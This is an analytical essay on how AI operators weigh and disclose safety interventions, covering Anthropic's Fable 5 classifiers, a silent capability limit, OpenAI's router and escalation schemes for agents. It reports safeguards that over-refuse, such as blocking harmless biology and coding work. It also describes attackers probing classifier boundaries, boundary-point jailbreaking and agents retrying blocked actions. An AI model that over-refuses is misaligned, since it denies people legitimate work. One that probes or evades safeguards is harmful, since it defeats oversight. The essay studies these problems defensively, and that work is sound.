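Let p be the chance that a session is going wrong, and L the harm it will do if nobody intervenes. An intervention prevents a share e of that harm, but it costs a harmless session c in delay, lost work or weaker answers. Its expected loss is

p(1 − e)L + (1 − p)c

The first term is the harm the intervention fails to prevent, and the second is the burden on harmless users. The operator should choose the intervention with the lowest total. Doing nothing prevents no harm and places no burden on harmless users, so its expected loss is pL.

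Suppose, with invented values, that L is 100. A reminder prevents 30% of the harm and causes a loss of 0.1 in a harmless session. A fallback prevents 70% and causes a loss of 2, and termination prevents 95% and causes a loss of 20.

| Chance that the session is going wrong | Do nothing | Reminder | Fallback | Termination | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 2.03 | 19.99 | Do nothing |
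| 2% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.56 | 19.70 | Reminder |
| 10% | 10.00 | 7.09 | 4.80 | 18.50 | Fallback |
| 50% | 50.00 | 35.05 | 16.00 | 12.50 | Termination |

The best choice changes from nothing to a reminder when p reaches about 0.3%, to a fallback at 4.5% and to termination at 42%. These thresholds come from comparing neighbouring interventions. A stronger intervention (2) beats a weaker one (1) when

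p/(1 − p) > (c₂ − c₁) / ((e₂ − e₁)L)

The left side is the odds that the session is going wrong. Moving from a reminder to a fallback does a harmless user an extra 1.9 units of harm and prevents another 40 units in a bad session. The fallback is therefore the better choice only if the odds exceed 1.9/40, or 0.0475, which means p must be above about 4.5%.

The values of e depend on why the operator is intervening. A reminder may do a lot for a coding agent that has drifted from its instructions, but it does almost nothing against a person who wants help with a weapon. If the reminder's e is zero, the operator should go straight from doing nothing to a fallback when p reaches about 2.8%. Ending a conversation with a person in crisis could make things worse, in which case termination would have a negative e and no value of p could justify it. The value of c also varies, since ending an agent's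 overnight job may waste hours of work, far more than ending a two-message chat.

### What one flag is worth

It is easy to confuse p with the accuracy of the detector. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 goes wrong, and a detector catches 90% of those sessions but also flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. (Anthropic measured the same 0.4% for wrongful blocks in Claude Code's auto mode, although it counted single actions and not whole sessions.)

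In a million sessions, 100 go wrong, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Only 90 of the about 4,090 flags are correct, so after one flag the probability p that a session has gone wrong is about 2%, which justifies only a reminder.

Switching to a fallback model would be worse than ignoring the flags. Over all 4,090 flagged sessions, doing nothing loses 9,000 units, sending reminders loses 6,700, and switching models loses 10,700. Switching prevents most of the harm, but it gives 4,000 people weaker answers. This overcorrection happens even with a detector that most people would call very good.

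Real operators don't know the base rate, the share of sessions that go wrong before any flag, and often can't find it out afterwards. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users whom Anthropic cut off in 2026 because their activity looked close to weapons work. Vaccine research can look the same, so Anthropic doesn't know whether these users were trying to make a weapon and can't confidently count the cases as correct flags or false positives.

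### A second flag

A second flag is strong evidence if it is independent of the first. The example detector flags 90% of sessions that are going wrong and 0.4% of harmless ones, so each independent flag multiplies the odds that a session is going wrong by 225. Those odds start at 1 to 9,999, rise to about 1 to 44 after one flag and reach about 5 to 1 after two. That makes p about 84%, far above the threshold for termination.

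Two flags from the same detector are rarely independent, because whatever caused a false positive the first time is usually still there. The classifiers in the Claude apps process the whole context again with each request, so the pharmacology student's toxin paper could trigger them repeatedly.

Errors also cluster by subject. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test that predates Anthropic's August changes to the classifier, put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. A student who sent five biology questions would probably have triggered five flags, and the last four would have given almost no information beyond the first.

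This dependence can remove most of the gain. Suppose that, among sessions with one flag, half of the harmless ones and 95% of the bad ones get a second. About 2,000 harmless sessions and 86 bad ones then have two flags. The second flag raises p only from 2% to 4%, which is still too low for a fallback.

Operators should get a second opinion from a source that makes different mistakes from the first. This may be a report from a person, or a detector that reads an agent's tool calls instead of the conversation. Running the same classifier twice is less useful because it mostly measures the classifier's consistency.

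### When the possible harm is catastrophic

Raising L from 100 to 100,000 changes all of these results. A fallback then beats a reminder once p exceeds about 1 in 21,000. The base rate in the example, 1 in 10,000, is already higher than that, so the operator should send every session on the dangerous subject to the weaker model without waiting for a flag. After a single flag, termination becomes the best choice, even though the session is still about 98% likely to be harmless.

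On its own, this argument can justify any restriction, because anyone can imagine a bad enough outcome. One check is to count only the harm that the model adds to what other models already make possible, as Anthropic did when it objected to withdrawing Fable 5. Anthropic applies the same test in the model's cybersecurity safeguards, trying to block Fable from discovering software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. It sees a benefit in letting Fable find and fix vulnerabilities that those models can find.

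The other check is whether the intervention works on determined attackers, who matter most. They will rephrase a blocked request or spread it over several accounts, so e may be much lower for them than for careless users, while the intervention burdens harmless users just as much.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to also block requests that are probably harmless but don't look very clearly safe. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. A wider margin produces more false positives but lets fewer dangerous requests through, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

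For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power plant | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits | Block until it can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
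| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, fixing known vulnerabilities | Allow, and accept some false positives |

In the second category, a legitimate request and a criminal one may use identical words. They differ in who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and the classifier cannot reliably detect either.

Anthropic set the widest margin for biology, launching Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked. Its assessments had found that the model could give a malicious actor significant help that was unavailable elsewhere, and it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic expected the block to frustrate legitimate users, but said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

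This reasoning is the large-L case from the example, though Anthropic published no estimate of the harm or its probability. If the alternative to a broad block was delaying Fable's release, a biologist who got an answer from a weaker model lost little, and everyone else got a better model sooner.

Users had two good objections. First, the block covered material with no plausible danger. In the outside test, Fable's safeguards stopped a question about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases of matter can coexist in a mixture. They blocked 15 of 15 questions in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, so they were no more lenient with schoolwork than with the subject they presumably targeted. The exact rates are uncertain with only 15 questions per subject. Anthropic had intended to block almost all biology, so these results reflect the design more than a malfunction,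 but they do show how much harmless material it covered. Second, in Claude Code, where the test ran, a blocked question produced an error instead of a weaker model's answer, which made each false positive more disruptive.

The block also affected people who weren't doing biology. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes trying to use Fable on its launch day to rewrite salmon, a program that measures gene activity from RNA data, in another programming language. Patro had already ported several of the lab's other programs with Anthropic's Opus models, mostly without trouble. Fable's safeguards immediately rejected the carefully written plan and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists translating code into more secure languages as benign cybersecurity work, and this job fits that description, so biological terms in the plan probably set off the classifier. The argument that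 biologists could wait for a better classifier doesn't cover Patro's request, which was for help with software.

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and had consulted experts inside and outside the company. It then generated new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable can now answer more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and give more support to clinicians. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

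The 85% reduction in fallbacks is good news for users, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the classifier makes. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, of which 10 involved dangerous requests. The new one would cause 150. If those still included all 10 dangerous requests, the other 140 would be false positives. If the new classifier missed five of the 10, the reduction would still be 85%, but half of the dangerous requests that the old classifier caught would now get through.

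Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research. It doesn't give the rate of missed requests before or after the change, or the share of biology questions that still fall back. The announcement is therefore good evidence that the change disrupts harmless users less, but it provides little evidence of how much protection remains.

### Escalation schemes for agents

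The operator of an agent has more options than the operator of a chatbot, and several researchers have proposed schemes for choosing among them. Wang and colleagues start by rating the agent on an Agency-Risk Index. They score 12 capabilities from 0 to 3, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much the agent remembers and carries forward), then divide the total by the maximum, 36. An agent with a total of 20 has an index of 0.56, which puts it in the third of four tiers.

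When the monitors find a violation, a controller weighs it by the agent's tier. The same violation leads to stricter containment for a more autonomous agent. In the researchers' example for an investment bank, the controls on a top-tier trading agent tighten in three stages:

- Closer monitoring, if it departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations.
- Loss of some tools, if it tries to trade an instrument it has no permission for.
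- Isolation in a simulated environment, if a position exceeds 150% of its limit.

The index describes what an agent can do but not what it has access to, so a simple agent with access to a payment system would get a low score. Wang and colleagues cover access separately, with factors such as the money at risk and how hard an error would be to reverse. In terms of expected loss, those factors are closer to L than the index is.

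They also weigh errors differently from Anthropic. One of their components checks that actions happen in a permitted order, such as approval before payment. If a record arrives too late for the component to sort it, the component may miss a violation, but they argue that it won't report one that didn't happen. They prefer this error because halting a legitimate workflow is often worse than missing an occasional breach. That may well be right for a bank's approval rules, where staff can find and correct a breach later, but it would be a poor policy for pathogen research. Both choices can be correct because L and c differ so much between the two settings.

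Tallam offers a set of six responses instead of a ladder:

| Response | What happens | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent waits until a condition holds or a time limit expires | Wait while the software rechecks its permissions |
| Escalate | A person or a more authorised system decides | Ask a manager about an unusually large refund |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | Let it pay refunds only on the current order |
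| Modify | The software rewrites the action before it takes effect | Replace a card number with a reference code |
| Defer | The action waits for a check, up to a deadline | Hold the payment until the fraud check finishes |
| Rollback | The software returns to a checkpoint and compensates for what the agent has done since | Recover a duplicate payment |

One response can follow another. A manager who receives an escalated refund might approve it with narrower permissions, and a deferred payment that passes its deadline might go to a manager. Several of the responses disrupt a harmless session very little. If software replaces a card number with a code, for example, the agent can usually finish a job that a refusal would have stopped. Because the scheme includes options with a low c, an operator can act at a lower p.

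Rollback is the most demanding of these interventions, because the software needs a checkpoint from before the action and a way to reverse the action. Tallam proposes that operators classify actions in advance by whether they can be reversed, and require explicit permission for those that can't, such as sending an email.

The two schemes fit together fairly well because Wang and colleagues' tiers help decide how strict to be, and Tallam's list gives more precise ways of being strict. Neither scheme has much evidence that its responses work.

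In Wang and colleagues' tests, language models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and judged the results. The framework blocked 58% of violations, compared with 12% and 2% for two existing monitoring tools with the same policy engine. The researchers report no separate results for the four levels of containment and no comparison with simply stopping the agent, so the part of the framework most relevant to overcorrection remains untested.

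Their false-positive rate also can't be used directly in the base-rate calculation, because it divides false alarms by all detections instead of by all harmless sessions. About two-thirds of their scenarios contained an attack, so most alarms will be correct. If the same system monitored a million sessions with 100 violations, false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones.

Tallam tested the core of the policy engine, which restricted permissions correctly in every trial, kept records that allowed each decision to be reconstructed, and took a few millionths of a second per decision. These tests didn't measure whether pausing, narrowing or rolling back makes an agent safer or leaves its work usable. Tallam names a full test on a live agent benchmark as the next step.

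### Stepping back down

Escalation schemes usually cover tightening controls in more detail than relaxing them. Without a procedure for lifting restrictions, one false positive can restrict a harmless user indefinitely.

The threshold for stepping down should be lower than the one for stepping up. If an operator switches models at p = 4.5% in both directions, a user whose conversation hovers around that value would get a different model every few messages. If the operator switches to the weaker model at 4.5% and back only below 2%, small fluctuations don't cause repeated switches, but some harmless users stay on the weaker model longer.

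The running score that Chen and colleagues use for coding agents could work this way. In the earlier illustration, the operator intervenes at 20, and each quiet step shrinks the score by about 15%. Four failed repeats in a row raise the score to 29. If the operator lifted the restriction at 5, the agent would need about 11 quiet steps to bring the score down that far.

If an agent has drifted from its instructions but then follows them for a dozen steps, it has probably recovered. But a person who asks for help with a toxin and then sends 12 messages about cooking has given the operator very little reason to think their intentions have changed. For dangerous requests, the operator should base any decision to relax the intervention on new information about the request or the person, such as a corrected classifier or proof of their profession.

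Time limits help when nobody is monitoring the agent. In Tallam's architecture, each permission that one agent passes to another expires after a set time, and pauses and deferred actions can have limits too. An operator could also put time limits on restrictions, so that a restricted agent regains its tools after an hour unless somebody renews the restriction. This suits suspected drift, but an attacker could wait out the hour, so a restriction that responds to an attack should last until someone has investigated.

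Permanent changes in an agent's freedom need a longer record. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, from an agent that only recommends actions to one that acts alone within audited limits. An agent advances by showing it is reliable. "Hard" rules block an action or send it to a person at every stage, while "soft" rules only add a warning that the software weighs with other evidence. Rewriting shared code history triggers a hard rule, and trading a volatile stock triggers a soft one. This is a sensible way to keep mild concerns from blocking actions, but Cheng and colleagues say they haven't tested it in production or against alternatives.

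### Caps, appeals and verified access

A cap limits how many times an intervention can repeat before the system responds differently. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Repeated blocks may mean that the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous, or that the classifier has misjudged the task. A person can often tell which of these is happening when further blocks would not make it clear.

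An operator can also set a cap across all users. If a detector normally flags 0.4% of sessions and the rate jumps to 4% overnight, the cause is more likely a fault in the detector or a change in the product than a tenfold rise in dangerous users. An alarm on the total would catch this before thousands of people received weaker answers. A coordinated attack could also raise the rate, so the operator should investigate before loosening any restrictions.

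Appeals correct individual mistakes. In the Claude apps, people can report a wrongly blocked request with "Send feedback", and Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. The reports help future users more than the person whose work has stopped. A more useful appeal would reach someone who could lift the restriction while the task still mattered. This would be excessive for a single weak answer but reasonable for a suspended account or a restriction that blocks a profession's work.

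Reports and appeals also provide evidence about false positives. They can undercount them, because many harmless users give up without complaining, or overcount them, because some people with bad intentions claim they were doing research.

Verified access lowers the base rate of dangerous sessions, because the operator checks who somebody is before relaxing the classifier for them. Suppose that only 1 session in a million is dangerous among vetted professionals, instead of 1 in 10,000. One flag from the example detector then gives a p of about 0.02%. If L is 100, the operator should do nothing about that flag.

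With L at 100,000, that flag would still justify a fallback, but the operator would no longer need to block unflagged sessions. So it makes sense to relax the safeguards for vetted users without removing them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for example, announces that security teams can apply for one of three levels of access to the company's most capable models, with classifiers that block less. The company's general models continue to block most cybersecurity work.

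OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why it helps to check users as well as their requests. "Find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a developer who wants to fix a program or from someone who wants to break into it. The pilot uses identity and trust to tell them apart, and offers more permissive models by invitation. Trusted users still have to follow OpenAI's rules against stealing data, writing malware and unauthorised testing.

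Vetting doesn't help everyone affected by false positives. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers, but its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company and whose biosafety and security controls it has reviewed. An independent scientist or a student at a small college may have no way to qualify. A school pupil with a question about giraffes shouldn't need to, and only a more precise classifier can help that pupil.

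Verification can also fail when someone steals a vetted account or a dishonest employee misuses one. That person would face weaker safeguards than an ordinary user, so the operator has to keep monitoring vetted accounts and be able to withdraw access quickly.

### When a mild start is wrong

Starting with the mildest intervention works well when harm builds slowly and the operator will soon see whether it has helped. For example, a coding agent that skips its tests can get a reminder first, because it can still run them later. If harm builds quickly or the operator won't soon see whether a mild step has helped, the operator should skip the mild steps.

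The clearest case is an action that nobody can undo. If an agent is about to delete the only copy of a database, a reminder still lets it go ahead, while blocking the command delays the work by perhaps a minute if the deletion was legitimate. Blocking has a slightly higher c and a much higher e, so it is the better choice even at a low p.

Strong evidence is another reason to skip the milder steps. In the example, a session with a 50% chance of going wrong has an expected loss of 35 with a reminder and 12.5 with termination. An operator who tries each step in turn accepts the larger expected loss while waiting for more evidence.

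Mild interventions can also help an attacker, who can learn something about where the boundary lies from each warning or refusal and adjust the next request. More attempts also make it more likely that one gets through, as with an agent that keeps retrying a blocked action. The operator has to respond to the series of attempts, for instance by restricting the account, because judging each one separately lets the attacker keep trying.

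An operator can take strong action immediately without shutting the agent down. With Wang and colleagues' trading agent, the operator could block new positions at once but still let the agent close existing ones. That would limit further losses without the risk of stopping the agent in the middle of a trade.

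## Whether users are told about an intervention

Feedback and appeals help only people who know that an operator has intervened, and many interventions leave no sign in the reply. In June 2026, Anthropic used such interventions to limit how well Claude Fable 5 could help people build other AI models.

### The silent safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, its launch post listed three subjects that would trigger a switch to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's reasoning, usually to train another model). Anthropic promised in the post to tell users whenever a switch happened. A fourth restriction appeared only in the system card, a 319-page safety document. It covered "frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models.

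*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the next day, quotes the passage in full. Anthropic would make Fable less effective at these tasks through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights without changing the rest of the model, so an operator can prepare the change in advance and apply it only to flagged requests. Fable would still answer, and the user would not be told about the intervention.

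Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The rate for those organisations could be much higher. If together they sent 0.1% of all traffic and received all the interventions, the safeguard would weaken about 30% of their answers.

Objections began within hours. Some critics opposed the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai complained that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Other critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, whose textbook describes how to build steering vectors, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically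 misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible safeguards and asked why there wasn't a visible one for AI research too.

Late on June 10, Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users would see when a flagged request fell back to Opus 4.8, and that API developers would receive a reason for each refusal. It also replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a changelog.

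Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic added a national security reason, saying it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notice to users but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

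The revised system card shows that weakening one skill without disturbing the rest of the model was difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The launched version didn't increase apparent distress, but in interviews Mythos 5 still preferred the visible fallback.

### Why an operator might stay silent

An attacker who can see which attempts are blocked can build on the ones that get through. The UK AI Security Institute has automated this search in a method called boundary-point jailbreaking. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, the method found jailbreaks that worked generally against Anthropic's classifiers. If the model instead returns slightly worse code, the attacker has to work out whether the safeguard fired or the model did a mediocre job, which takes longer and is harder to automate.

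Hiding an intervention from users can also reduce the number of harmless users it affects. Attackers who can find a classifier's boundary will work just outside it, so a visible classifier needs a wider safety margin. Anthropic made this argument in its statement about the reversal, which frb reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Anthropic said that an invisible safeguard could have a narrower target and very few false positives, and that making it visible would produce more false positives until the classifiers improved.

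These arguments are serious, especially where one successful attack could do enormous damage. But they apply at least as well to biology and cybersecurity, where Anthropic chose visible safeguards from the start. The essay raises the same puzzle, noting that Fable could have pretended to search for software vulnerabilities and returned only trivial ones. Anthropic's statement suggests a more practical explanation, which is that robust visible safeguards take time to build and the company wanted to release the model quickly.

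A capable attacker might also detect an intervention that users aren't told about. One commenter on the essay expected Chinese developers to study the pattern for a few hours and then treat weakened answers as refusals. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen Fable's full ability in AI research has nothing to compare the answers with. Neither had tested it. A developer could measure whether Fable's code runs faster than another model's, but that wouldn't show how much better Fable could have done.

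Later evidence weakens the argument about false positives. By September 2026, Anthropic counted frontier LLM development among the categories where its classifiers produced the fewest false positives, even though the safeguard had been visible for three months. The company published no rates, and the silent version may have been even more accurate. But visibility evidently didn't cause a lasting high error rate.

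### What silence costs users

The most direct drawback of a silent intervention is that users can't report its errors, because all they see is a poor answer. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* credits such reports with much of the improvement in Anthropic's earlier safeguards.

Not telling users about the safeguard also affects people whose answers it never changes. A researcher who gets bad code from Fable can't tell whether the cause was an ordinary mistake or the safeguard. The essay's author and several friends in AI safety research couldn't tell whether the restriction covered their projects, and they hesitated to use Fable at all. Anthropic's 0.03% estimate didn't include this loss, which could easily exceed the effect on flagged requests.

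Evaluators face a similar problem. If a weakened version of the model gives some of the test answers, the score mixes its performance with the full model's. A user who replied to Anthropic's statement pointed out that the visible fallback lets evaluators filter results by the model that produced them.

Finally, outsiders can't tell when a silent safeguard is applied more broadly. Users might notice that the model had become worse at some kind of work, but many things can cause that. Earlier in 2026, for example, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code in ways that degraded its performance. If silent safeguards had been in use, they would have been another possible cause, and the developers could not have tested for it.

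Suppose a silent safeguard wrongly weakens 10 answers in 100,000, and a visible one wrongly switches 100 to another model. The visible safeguard does less harm overall if an undetected weak answer harms a user more than ten times as much as a labelled switch. That seems likely for research code, where a hidden flaw in training code could waste days of experiments, while a labelled switch may delay the user by a few minutes, or not at all if the second model does well. One commenter on the essay was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper, and found the work so good that they knew about the switch only from the notice.

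### Delay, verification and outside audit

An operator could delay the notice, for instance by sending each user a weekly list of affected requests, to try to keep the protection that silence offers while still informing honest users. If an attack needs 1,000 rounds and each depends on the result of the last, a weekly notice would stretch it from hours to about 19 years. Attackers can shorten this by trying thousands of variants in each round or by using many accounts. The delay also hurts honest users. Once notified, a researcher could report the error and repeat the work, but might already have relied on the weakened answer for up to a week.

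Another option is to notify only users whose identity and purpose the operator has checked. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* ends with a reflection by Fable that suggests this, along with firm limits on scope and independent audits. (Fable had read press coverage of the dispute, so these may not be its own ideas.) Anthropic already runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. If it promised verified researchers a notice whenever it intervened, they could trust any answer that came without one. Independent researchers and students would still not know whether an intervention had affected their answers, and a dishonest employee at a verified organisation could pass the notices to an attacker.

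An outside auditor could inspect a sample of flagged requests, estimate the false-positive rate and publish any change in the safeguard's scope. This would address the worry that the safeguard could quietly widen, and it would give attackers little help. But individual users still wouldn't know when an answer they received was unreliable.

Combining the three would address many of the objections to silence, but an unverified user still wouldn't find out in time to avoid relying on a weakened answer. In a subject such as AI development, where much of the flagged work is legitimate, a visible fallback seems better. The operator can still discourage probing by suspending accounts that make repeated attempts or by charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic now does in this category. Silence is easier to defend where one successful attack could be catastrophic and few honest people need the answer,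 but it should still be accompanied by an outside audit.

### The dispute over OpenAI's router

OpenAI had faced complaints about notice nine months earlier over ChatGPT's safety router, which revealed a switch only if the user asked.

Disclosure on request is better than none, but users have to suspect a change and ask at the right moment. The router judged each message separately, so the question "which model is this?" could go to a different model from the one that answered the previous message. The question might even cause the switch, as a question about the model's identity did in lex-au's informal test.

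The Decoder reports that users called the router patronising. Some also complained that OpenAI was blurring the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. OpenAI first presented this kind of routing as a response to "acute distress", but Nick Turley later described it as covering sensitive and emotional topics in general. The test by lex-au suggested that even harmless personal prompts often triggered the router. Users couldn't check the router's scope without a notice on each reply, whether or not OpenAI had widened it since the first announcement.

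OpenAI's reasons for discretion differed from Anthropic's. OpenAI intended the second model to help the user, so it had less reason to hide the switch from attackers. But a notice could do harm if it told someone in pain that software had classified them as distressed. The operator can avoid this by naming the model that answered and leaving out the person's state of mind.

### Four kinds of disclosure

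"Transparent" can refer to four different disclosures: that a policy exists, that it acted on a particular message, why it acted, and how to contest the decision. The operator of the silent Fable safeguard disclosed only that the policy existed, and not prominently. Even the developer guide that Bricken and colleagues published on launch day listed only the three visible categories.

| Disclosure | Claude apps | Claude API | ChatGPT safety switching |
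|---|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | Help pages list the subjects | Documentation lists the categories | Release notes in September 2026 said that it could happen |
| It acted on this message | A notice, and a label naming the model | A refusal, or a record of the switch | In 2025, only when the user asked; unclear now |
| Why it acted | General explanation on the help pages | Usually a category and a short explanation | Broad topics in 2025; no triggers in the 2026 notes |
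| How to contest it | A feedback button | Feedback, and an appeal form announced in June | Unclear |

Anthropic now does well on the first two. Its help page for Opus 5 and 5.5 describes all fallbacks as transparent. The reason for a particular switch can be harder to find. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a June notice that the safeguards had "flagged something in this session", without naming the subject. This vagueness probably gives little protection, because an attacker mainly needs to know whether a request was flagged. An honest user needs the category to reword the request or find the file that caused the problem.

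Developers get more detail. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal normally comes with a category, such as "frontier_llm", and an explanation that the developer can show to users. Both fields can be empty if the refusal doesn't fit a named category. On launch day, a streamed reply carried no marker if the switch to the fallback model happened before the first word. Anthropic has since added a marker at the start of these replies.

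But all this information goes to the developer, and the developer's users may see none of it. A company that builds a tutoring app on Fable could let Opus answer a biology question without telling the student, even though Anthropic had fully disclosed the intervention to the company.

Contesting a decision is the least developed of the four. Anthropic doesn't promise to reply to feedback or review the blocked request again. The formal process on its appeals page covers banned accounts, organisations on hold and warnings, but not individual flagged messages in the apps.

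OpenAI has been more open about safety interventions in Codex than about safety switching in ChatGPT. Codex users saw a message when a safety check on GPT-5.6 stopped a reply.

Disclosure also varies between interventions in the same product. Anthropic labels every model switch in the Claude apps, but a user who notices that Claude has become more critical halfway through a long chat cannot reliably tell whether a reminder caused it.

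## Checking whether an intervention worked

An operator knows which conversations received a reminder or a switch of model, even when the users don't. Finding out whether the intervention helped takes more work, because an audit has to answer four separate questions. Take the agent that tried to delete old branches from a team's shared server:

| Question | For the branch-deleting agent |
|---|---|
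| Did the intervention fire correctly? | Did the deletion really go beyond what the developer wanted? |
| Did the software apply it? | Did the block stop the command, or only record an objection? |
| Did behaviour change because of it? | Would the agent have deleted the branches otherwise, and did it find another way to delete them later? |
| Did the person or the task end up better off? | Did the developer get a tidy server, with nothing missing and without a long delay? |

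Operators often report a count of blocks instead. When Anthropic announced auto mode, it wrote that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial by the classifier, and called this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But in Anthropic's own tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls. If such errors are independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls each would include a denial, even if no agent tried anything dangerous. Answering the first question would require examining the individual blocks, and the other three questions would still be open.

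A recorded block may not have stopped anything. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for invented content in the output of an agent system Wu runs alone. At one point in the monitor's development, its enforcing mode silently did nothing. In a 12-day test of that mode, the monitor raised no flags. Wu had decided beforehand how to report such a result, and gave the monitor's precision (the share of flags that are correct) as undefined, because it was zero divided by zero. A test with no flags looks the same whether nothing went wrong, the monitor missed everything or nobody had connected it properly. An operator can rule out the last of these by planting a known bad case and checking that the software stops it.

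An intervention can also trigger when it should, take effect and still make the agent less likely to succeed at its task. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that require combining facts, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. GLM-4.7's success rate fell by 0 to 4 percentage points under the same interventions.

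Vasudev and colleagues recommend counting two things: recoveries, where a task fails without the intervention and succeeds with it, and disruptions, where the reverse happens. If p is the failure rate without the intervention, r the share of failures it recovers and d the share of successes it disrupts, the success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d

In a pilot with 50 household tasks in a simulator, the failure rate without the intervention was 89%. The intervention rescued about 12% of runs that would have failed and disrupted about 56% of runs that would have succeeded. These rates imply a net gain of about 4.5 percentage points in the success rate, which is positive only because there were so few successes to disrupt. If the failure rate had been 50%, the same rates of rescue and disruption would have lowered the success rate by 22 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best-supported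 gain was 2.8 points.

A pilot this small can reveal a disastrous effect, but its estimates are rough. The agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks without the intervention, so d depends on very few cases. Agents can also succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so some apparent recoveries and disruptions will be due to chance. Running the agent twice without any intervention would show how many to expect from chance alone.

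### Logging without acting

The safest way to try a new trigger is shadow mode, in which the software records when it would have intervened but doesn't intervene. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a new Anthropic classifier this way on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. From that rate, an operator can estimate roughly how many refusals to expect, but not how many of the flags were right or what users would have done after a refusal.

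Shadow mode can still catch mistakes early. Wu's monitor produced a systematic false accusation on its first live run, and Wu fixed the error before the monitor could act. But shadow mode can't show how traffic will change once the intervention takes effect, when people reword blocked requests and agents retry them. A detector in shadow mode also protects nobody, so an operator should leave the existing safeguard on while testing its replacement.

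Some researchers turn the intervention on after a shadow period and compare the two periods. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a browser extension that checks chatbot replies for possible problems. For one week it logged its findings silently, and for the next it showed them to users as warnings. Between the two weeks, participants answered a survey about chatbot risks, and the survey alone might have made them more careful.

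Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead because rates of misbehaviour vary even without an intervention. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured misbehaviour in ChatGPT over several months. The rates often varied more during one model's deployment than they changed when OpenAI replaced the model. An operator who adds a reminder after a bad week will probably see a better week next, even if the reminder has no effect.

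### Replaying a conversation

An operator can avoid that problem by copying a conversation up to the trigger and continuing it twice, once with the intervention and once without. Both versions have the same history, so differences between users or weeks can't explain the result. Lu and colleagues did something similar by replaying conversations with activation capping on.

The weakness of replaying a conversation is that the user wrote their later messages in response to the original replies. Suppose a model told a user that their theory was brilliant, and the user wrote back, "I knew you'd see it." In the replay, a steered model might express doubt and still receive the same message. After a few turns, the conversation is no longer realistic.

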